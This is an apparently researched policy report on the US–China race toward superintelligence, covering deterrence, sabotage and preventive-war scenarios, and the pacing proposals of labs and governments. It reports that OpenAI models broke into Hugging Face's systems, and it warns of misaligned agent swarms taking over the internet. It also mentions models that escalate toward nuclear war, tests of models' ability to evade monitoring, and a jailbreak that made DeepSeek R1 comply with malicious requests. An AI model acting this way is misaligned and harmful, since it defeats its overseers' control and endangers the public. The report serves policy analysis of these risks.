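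Xi sounds more concerned. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI must remain under human control, according to a Korean-language report by the Chinese state broadcaster CRI, *시진핑 주석, 인공지능이 인류의 통제 아래 있도록 해야* (2026). He also asked how people could get along with "thinking machines" (Xinhua, *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges*, 2026). But Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, saw his attendance as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. If so, Xi may both fear the danger more and value victory more. Because C compares a catastrophe with a victory, it could fall even as he became more worried.

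Speeches are also weak evidence of what either leader believes. The country that is behind gains if it persuades the other to slow down, so American officials have reason to discount Xi's warnings. Beijing has less reason to discount Trump's remarks, because a president who wanted China to stop would be unlikely to call the danger a hoax. Even if Xi fears losing control of AI as much as Compton feared igniting the atmosphere, he has to expect the United States to keep going, and in a trust dilemma that expectation is enough to keep China racing.

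## Would the first country to build superintelligence dominate, and would its rival let it?

How much a country loses by coming second depends on what the winner could do with a superintelligence, and on whether the loser would wait for the winner to finish building it. Models of AI races represent this loss as a single number.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage, in technology and other areas, large enough for "complete world domination". Being much stronger than everyone else isn't enough. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get the governments it wanted. A country could build superintelligence first, become the leading power by a wide margin and still have to bargain with its rival.

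### Four routes to dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare a country with the only superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But superior technology doesn't fully explain that conquest, because smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped Cortés. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two versions of the fear that one country would dominate: a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms every enemy system, and economic growth fast enough to change the balance of power.

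James Fearon answers these fears in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The table lists the main routes to dominance alongside the countermeasures he describes.

| Route | What the leader's AI would do | How a nuclear-armed rival could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Disable or take over the rival's nuclear command systems | Cut the systems off from outside networks and check orders against random codes printed on paper |
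| Finding hidden weapons | Locate every submarine and mobile launcher at once | Add decoys and hide more weapons |
| Missile defence | Shoot down every incoming missile | Use missiles that change course, undersea drones or smuggled bombs |
| Very fast growth | Outproduce the rival in every kind of weapon | Keep the ability to destroy a few cities, which doesn't take a large economy |

Fearon argues that growth driven by AI wouldn't let the United States dictate to China, because nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea, for example, has 2% of China's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads and an economy hundreds of times larger, and still couldn't make North Korea give up its weapons programme.

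A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Suppose a country hides 100 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each one.

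This assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but a new sensor might reveal every submarine at once. An unnoticed fault in that sensor could also save them all, and nobody can rehearse the attack to find such faults. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could give its owner a reliable estimate of the odds.

A perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough either, because bombs don't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

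The main weakness in Fearon's case is that the countermeasures take time. Submarines, for example, take years to build. If AI packed a decade of weapons research into one year, a rival might not be able to respond soon enough. Some of the countermeasures would also be frightening. Nuclear bombs hidden in a rival's cities would preserve deterrence but make an accident or a theft much more likely.

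Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They repeat a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how people might defeat them. Fearon replies that if AI might do anything the laws of physics allow, no defence is worth planning, and the only sensible policy would be to stop all research on such AI everywhere. Racing for those powers would make little sense, because people couldn't trust even their own government with them.

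Even under Fearon's argument, a country with much better AI might win many smaller disputes. Nuclear weapons deter an invasion of the homeland, but they don't determine who gets an island or a trade agreement. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can beat a stronger opponent.

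A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to race to AGI. The winner won't rule the world unless AGI undermines nuclear deterrence, and undermining deterrence would endanger everyone, whoever wins.

### Would a lead last?

Spies might erase a lead before anyone could use it. A rival that steals a model's weights gets in hours what took its owner months and billions of dollars to develop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a scale of five security levels. Only the top level would keep out a determined operation by a powerful state, and they put AI companies at level two or three.

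They also argue that one step forward in AI probably wouldn't be enough to dominate. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the winner needs a long lead, and theft and distillation make that hard to keep.

Stealing an American model wouldn't make China equal to the US, because China would still have far fewer chips to run it on. And if AI were improving itself quickly, the stolen copy would soon be out of date.

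### The case for racing

According to Mateusz, two 2024 essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, did the most to spread the case for racing.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a "decisive economic and military advantage" and thinks the survival of the free world is at stake. He wants a large American lead because it gives "room to maneuver". A country two years ahead can spend six months making its AI safe and still be well ahead, while a country only two months ahead would fall behind. A large lead could also help Washington negotiate and oversee an international safety regime, because a rival with no realistic chance of winning gives up little by accepting safety rules.

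Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would use "robust military superiority" to deter its enemies and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, those outside would have more reason to accept the same bargain. Much of this plan would still hold even if Fearon is right, because it doesn't require world domination.

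Supporters of racing also argue that it would bring people new medicines and higher incomes sooner. They add that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, which may be able to do some of the research themselves, so a country that slows down may slow its safety work as well.

The case for an American lead is strongest if China will build a superintelligence whatever the United States does. An American halt would then add the danger of Chinese domination without removing the danger of losing control, while a lead would at least give the United States a chance to be careful. Supporters only need to think that a government that has to face elections is less likely to abuse such power than the Chinese Communist Party, even if its leaders aren't especially virtuous.

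### Objections and replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in even the likely winner's interest. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for joint racing to 1 because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because victory may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that is better whatever the rival does.

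But with these numbers a country still loses nothing by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether it races or not, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their conclusion therefore also depends on their argument that cooperation has benefits of its own, such as shared safety research. If these benefits raised the payoff from joint restraint to 4, each country would do better to hold back if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. They mean the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so this 50% threshold is just an illustration.

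Their other objections don't depend on the payoffs. If the winner aligned its AI, it would prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, but a small group could still misuse the system, a rival could start a preventive war, or people could gradually hand power to machines. Laws and treaties also take time, however fast the AI improves.

Racing weakens technical safety work as well. A test that finds a model dangerous is useful only if the developer is willing to stop, and a developer determined to come first may not be. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next.

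A supporter of racing can answer some of this. The danger of theft is a reason to improve security, whether or not a country races. A country with a long lead could stop when a test went badly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, which is a large concession because many supporters of racing believe this about China. The two philosophers reply that nobody can be certain of it, and that China is more likely to race if the US does. China's limits on imports of Nvidia chips are some evidence for their view.

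A harder question for Aschenbrenner is who would use the American lead to pause development. A company that stopped for six months would lose to its American rivals long before China caught up. The government could make all the companies stop together, but only if it wanted to, and Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States finish building a superintelligence and then accept American terms.

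### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on the opposite assumption, that any great power would sabotage a rival that seemed about to build a superintelligence. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without the other destroying it.

MAIM depends on four premises. A country must believe that a rival's superintelligence would threaten its survival, either because the rival would use it to dominate or would lose control of it. The country must be able to detect the project before it succeeds. It must be able to wreck the project without bringing unacceptable harm on itself. And the rival must know all this in advance, so that it doesn't try.

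Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Hackers or bribed insiders secretly spoil a model while the developer trains it.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or the power stations that supply it.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

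They regard bombing as a last resort and hope that threats and cyberattacks would make it unnecessary. They also suggest building large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is helpful up to a point:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a country must not do | Launch a nuclear attack | Try to build a superintelligence alone |
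| How its rival would know | Satellites and radar detect the missiles within minutes | Spies have to judge how capable an unfinished model will be |
| What the rival does | Destroys the attacker's cities | Wrecks the project |
| When the rival does it | After the attack begins | Before the project is finished |

Unlike nuclear deterrence, in which each country waits until the other attacks, MAIM requires each to be ready to strike first at a country that hasn't attacked anybody.

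### Would the threat work?

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan needs a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. Large data centres are easy to find, but satellite photographs don't show what the computers inside are training. Outsiders learned how capable OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system was only when the company published the proof.

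Poor security partly solves this problem, because spies who can steal a model can also find out how good it is. But this stops working as security improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI companies become very hard to hack, sabotage will no longer be possible, leaving only missile strikes. One country might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there.

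Sabotage might also achieve little. The Stuxnet virus destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI company can keep copies of its work in several places. After an attack, researchers would keep finding better methods, which would let them do more with the surviving chips. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be relatively easy, but others, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, doubt it.

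The threat is also weaker against the United States than against China. If the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, China would have to destroy about 89% of it to bring it down to China's level. Destroying Colossus 2 would leave the other American companies running. China has only about three sites as large as Horinger, so the United States would have far fewer targets to hit.

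The worst problem may be that nobody knows where the red line is. The same data centre can train commercial products and models that are steps towards superintelligence, and often one model will be both. The American government's habit of calling all AI "Super Intelligence" makes a warning harder to word. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM can deter leaders only if they already believe in it. A president who thinks AI takeover is a hoax may not expect China to risk war over a training run.

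Wildeford and Delaney set out their doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that fear of losing would push each side to release an unfinished, unsafe system before the other could. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable countries would threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make such threats stabilising.

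The threats MAIM describes may well come, which makes it more convincing as a prediction of a dangerous period than as a way to keep the peace. Even if it worked, it would probably delay superintelligence rather than stop it permanently, because better methods would eventually let developers use smaller data centres that are harder to find. The delay would still be valuable if the two governments used it to negotiate.

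### Preventive war

A preventive war is one that a country starts because it expects to be in a worse position later, even if its rival isn't planning an attack. Governments have considered preventive attacks over nuclear weapons. In 1963 the Kennedy administration discussed striking China's nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet Union about it, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

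An attack over AI would be harder to justify and more dangerous, because both countries now have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues, citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't fight over it, and leaders couldn't be sure that bombing would end the programme. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a July 2025 article by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues, also argues that AI is unlikely to cause a major war.

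Still, the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Karl Mueller notes in his chapter of the RAND collection that a state that already has AGI might also strike, to stop others from getting it.

Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can do. Fearon may be right that no AI could disarm China, but a Chinese leader who didn't believe this would still be afraid. Trump's claim that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins" is therefore dangerous, because it gives a rival who believes it a reason to attack. But Mueller points out that China might be content to let the Americans do the expensive work first and then copy them.

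He describes three ways to discourage an attack: protect the data centres, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive, for instance by sharing technology. Threats work badly against sabotage because the victim may not know who did it, or even that it was sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour protection. They want the American AI industry to be resilient enough to survive an attack, so that China has less reason to try one. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable.

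Resilience to sabotage has a drawback too. If China couldn't stop an American superintelligence by sabotage, it would have to trust the United States, build its own superintelligence or rely on its nuclear weapons.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan is the most likely place for the rivalry over AI to turn into a war. China claims the island, the United States might defend it, and TSMC's factories there make most of the chips that American AI companies use.

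Beijing wanted Taiwan long before AI chips mattered, so AI would probably add to its existing motives. But because of export controls, China gets few of TSMC's best chips, so a war or blockade that closed TSMC's factories would slow American AI more than Chinese AI. The more effective the controls are, the less a closure would set back Chinese AI.

China couldn't expect to capture working factories, because they need parts and maintenance from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, as well as thousands of engineers who might leave or refuse to help. Destroying them would slow the growth of the American lead but wouldn't erase it, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. That might be enough for a Chinese government that thought the next two or three years would decide the contest, but not for one that expected it to last decades. A war would also do enormous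 damage to China's economy.

Fearon thinks AI could also improve targeting and so help China disable American bases and ships, which Chinese missiles already threaten, at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he expects AI to help defenders more on the whole, because attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground. Forces invading Taiwan would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea.

### Less time to think in a nuclear crisis

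In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more, and he correctly reported a false alarm. He had a few minutes to decide, and Rendall and colleagues fear that military AI will leave people less time.

If one side automates its forces so that they react in seconds, the other will want to do the same, and a call between leaders may come too late. A government that fears losing its missiles or its leaders in a first strike might let a machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" that could order retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control nuclear weapons, but a weaker country that is losing ground might not feel able to wait for a person to decide.

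AI might also give better advice than a frightened general, but the evidence is poor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models showed worrying tendencies to escalate towards nuclear war, but those models are long out of date. A newer model might be much wiser, but an enemy might still be able to manipulate it, or it might miss something Petrov would have noticed.

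Secret cyberattacks add another danger. If each country has hidden malicious software in the other's command systems and doesn't know that the other has done the same, both may enter a crisis expecting to win. Fearon suggests that the effect could be the reverse, because a general who suspects that his own systems are compromised will be less confident about starting a conflict. The outcome depends on whether leaders' worry about their own systems outweighs their overconfidence in what they have done to the enemy's.

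Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A country that isn't sure any of its weapons would survive may feel that it has to launch at once instead of waiting to check a warning. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to want China to be confident that some of its nuclear weapons would survive, even while the United States tries to stay ahead in AI.

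## Has the rivalry reduced safety work so far?

Since 2025 the US government has dropped some AI safety rules and tried to block others, often giving competition with China as a reason. The rivalry's effect on what AI companies do is harder to show, because American companies were already cutting corners to compete with one another before any Chinese company was close behind them.

### What Washington repealed and what it kept

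President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

China was probably not the main reason for the repeal. Republicans had already promised it in their July 2024 platform, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal, so the alarm it caused in Washington came too late to influence the decision.

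The repeal may also have done less harm than it seems. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would have fallen below Biden's reporting threshold. But the Commerce Department could have lowered it, and officials would have had more than a year's practice at reading such reports before the accidents of 2026.

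The July 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*, directed agencies to remove rules that hindered AI and to steer federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. It also recommended research into controlling AI systems, tests of whether frontier models could help someone build biological weapons, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. The plan therefore treated some safety work as compatible with competing, but it gave developers no new duties.

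The federal AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 to test frontier models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It now concentrates on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the dangers of foreign AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," but the old institute had no power to limit them. OpenAI and Anthropic had let it test their models voluntarily, and they continued to work with the center. The main loss was in emphasis, because Lutnick's list of priorities left out the risk of losing control of AI.

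The administration has tried harder to stop the states from regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz defended a ten-year ban on state AI laws as necessary to beat China, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue states whose AI laws it considered burdensome. Days later New York's governor signed a safety law anyway. It resembles a law California passed that September, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

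### Lobbying that cited China

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws, warning that a patchwork of such laws would weaken America's lead. That August the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that would help China get ahead, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI law. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note.

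This lobbying is easier to document than its effect. Nearly every senator rejected the argument in the 99 to 1 vote. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024, but he said he objected because it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

Anthropic also cites China, but mostly to argue for chip controls. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap. In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, also urged the government to go further than Trump's executive order on AI and require tests for dangers including loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in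 its dominance.

Such rules would hardly reduce the American advantage in compute, which Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts at ten to one. If safety rules took as much as 5% of American compute, the advantage would still be 9.5 to 1. Delay is a more serious problem, because holding back every new American model for six months would erase much or all of the United States' lead over China.

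### The slowdown of September 2026

OpenAI slowed down first, after the July accident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by 18 August the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

In September, Jacob Coxon, who had done safety research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Days later, Sam Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly alongside other companies, as The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reported.

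Amodei (2026) followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

By "pacing" Amodei meant that companies should keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outsiders confirming that they had. He proposed three steps:

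1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. That lets outsiders see how fast the company is moving but doesn't require it to slow down. Limits on speed were part of the second step. Amodei wanted an antitrust exemption for that step because competitors who agree to slow down may violate antitrust law.

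Altman answered that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for Congress. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), his main concrete commitment was that OpenAI would write a safety case before any training run likely to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. Earlier company policies had mostly dealt with finished models. But Altman promised no particular speed either, and OpenAI would judge its own arguments.

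### How the two men dealt with China

Amodei thought that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing would not cost the United States its lead. But the best Chinese models are less than a year behind, so a delay that long would use up the lead unless something slowed China as well. This helps explain why he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Beijing called this a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

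Two months later the Commerce Department restricted remote access, which was part of what Amodei wanted on China. Congress has still not passed a safety law requiring companies to admit evaluators.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never shows how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

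Altman spent less time on China. He rejected competitive pressure as an excuse for recklessness and asked for Washington's help with international coordination. He said the shift towards safety would have downsides but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

### The government's response

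Trump treated the proposal mainly as a matter of who was ahead, telling reporters on 13 September that the United States was leading by a lot. He also said he wouldn't downplay people's concerns, but made his "hoax" remark the next day.

Vice President Vance was more guarded. He said the risks concerned the administration, but he found it odd that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", which felt to him like a "Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). His suspicion has some basis, since rules that a rich company can easily afford to follow may keep out a smaller one.

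The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that the administration has since begun setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence.

### Did the companies slow down?

OpenAI's Altman and Brockman wrote in a 30 November essay that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The essay names no outsider who could verify this, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out.

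Any slowdown is hard to see in the results. Charts that Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, the last of which scores well above Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心. OpenAI's chart ends with an unreleased model from November. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress might have been even faster without the pauses, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

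METR reached that estimate with unusually good access to Anthropic, so the company has begun to carry out its promise. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The public therefore received METR's conclusions but little of the evidence for them.

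In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation and listed the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the more specific proposal that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they were good enough at monitoring their AI.

Loss measures how badly a model, before its later training, predicts the next fragment of text, so lower is better. For OpenAI's models, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when they began to solve open mathematical problems. Because loss is a logarithm, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among e^0.99, or about 2.7, equally likely fragments, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing among about 2.1.

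In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but raised three problems. First, a limit on loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, companies could make their loss look worse without making the model weaker. Third, a limit might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned AI.

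He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). These measures are sensible, but by early December the two companies were still discussing what to measure and had not agreed on any limit.

### China's framework and its companies' promises

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, warns that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from people. A second version, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is only guidance, though, and China's binding rules for chatbots deal mostly with what the chatbots may say.

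Beijing has also relaxed its plans for regulation. The State Council listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. Competition with the United States may have contributed, but so may a weak economy and the government's habit of testing narrow rules before passing broad ones.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of safety commitments. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about their work. Zhipu had gone further at a summit in Seoul that May, where it joined American companies in promising to publish a policy on severe risks by February 2025. It missed that deadline. By late 2025, twelve companies worldwide had published such policies, none of them Chinese.

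### Ratings on the same scale

The Future of Life Institute had outside experts grade companies from both countries in July and December 2025. On its scale an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth none.

| Company | Country | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 1.76 | 2.08 |
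| xAI | United States | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Zhipu | China | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| Alibaba | China | Not graded | 0.98 |

The December average was 1.87 for the American companies and 1.04 for the Chinese ones. Three American companies account for the whole difference, since xAI and Meta scored about as low as the Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Zhipu improved the most in those five months. No company in either country got better than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

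The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it has an interest in harsh grades. Its method also favours companies that publish a lot about themselves, which is less common in China, where companies rely more on government rules. And the grades are a year old, which is a long time in this industry.

Testing the models directly avoids the problem of publicity. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center also promotes American AI, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Still, the result concerns misuse by customers and doesn't show which models would be easier to control if they were far more capable.

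### What anyone knows about spending and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022. About 40% of the safety articles had an American author and 12% a Chinese one. The count includes many articles that have little to do with superintelligence and leaves out research that companies don't publish. A 2025 estimate on LessWrong put the number of people working full time on AI safety worldwide at about 1,100, a little over half of them in technical research.

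Congress allowed the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024. American technology companies have since committed $800 billion a year to AI, about 80,000 times as much. China formed a counterpart to the institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions and has no published budget.

Chinese companies do not appear to publish what they spend on safety, and American ones publish very little. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate whether safety's share of spending has risen or fallen in either country since the rivalry intensified. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute. If they all did this and counted safety work the same way, outsiders could see the trend.

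### Safety work that the rivalry has encouraged

Fear of China gives American companies and officials a reason to spend more on security. According to Chhabra, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies in September 2025, wherever in the world they operate. Measures that stop a spy from copying a model's weights might also stop a misaligned model from copying itself. A government that wants to show that Chinese models are unsafe has to develop good safety tests, which it can also use on American models.

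National security can even be a reason to pause AI research. The National Security Agency has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to keep any further work within a small group that coordinates with it, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026). The administration had mocked the idea of guardrails, but it asked for this one when it saw a specific danger.

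These efforts mostly protect against spies, hackers and terrorists. They do much less to find out whether a model would deceive its own developer. Secrecy can also make it harder for outsiders to check for such deception, as Anthropic's redactions show, though the company was worried about all its competitors, not just Chinese ones.

### American rivals or China?

Some of the best-documented lapses happened when American companies were competing mainly with each other, not with Chinese companies. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, Google rushed to release its own chatbot, and employees told reporters that the company had dismissed their ethical concerns. In May 2024, OpenAI compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, according to The Washington Post. Jan Leike, who had led the team with the 20% promise, resigned that month and complained that safety had taken second place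 to "shiny products".

R1 provides some evidence that a Chinese company can have the same effect. A week after R1's release, Altman wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He would probably have reacted the same way if an American company had released an equally good and cheap model.

Competition has also changed the companies' written policies. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax some safeguards if another developer, from any country, releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training if its safety measures fell behind. Kaplan said it made little sense to stop alone while competitors kept going.

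The ratings also suggest that China isn't the main influence on individual companies' safety work. All five American companies face the same Chinese rivals, yet their December scores range from 1.10 to 2.67. Pressure from China could still be lowering all five scores.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames a race for market share and investors' money. He also notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for everyone to slow down. Even OpenAI described its September pause as a setback for the company, not for the United States.

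National rivalry explains more of what the government has done. Officials often cite China when they oppose rules that would bind every American company. So the rivalry may have reduced safety mainly by protecting competition among American companies from regulation.

Internal records of why companies released models when they did would be the best evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. Researchers could also use the restrictions on remote access to chips to check whether the rivalry has mattered. If the restrictions leave Chinese models further behind in 2027, and fear of China has been keeping safety tests short, American companies should start to spend longer on them. If the tests stay as short as before, competition among American companies is the likelier cause. A new law or another serious accident could also lengthen the tests, so researchers would need to know how long the tests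 took before the restrictions began, and companies do not consistently publish that.

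## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They have not agreed to any limit on what either country may build. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described two other understandings, on testing models before release and on military decisions, but China is not known to have confirmed either.

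### Geneva and Lima, 2024

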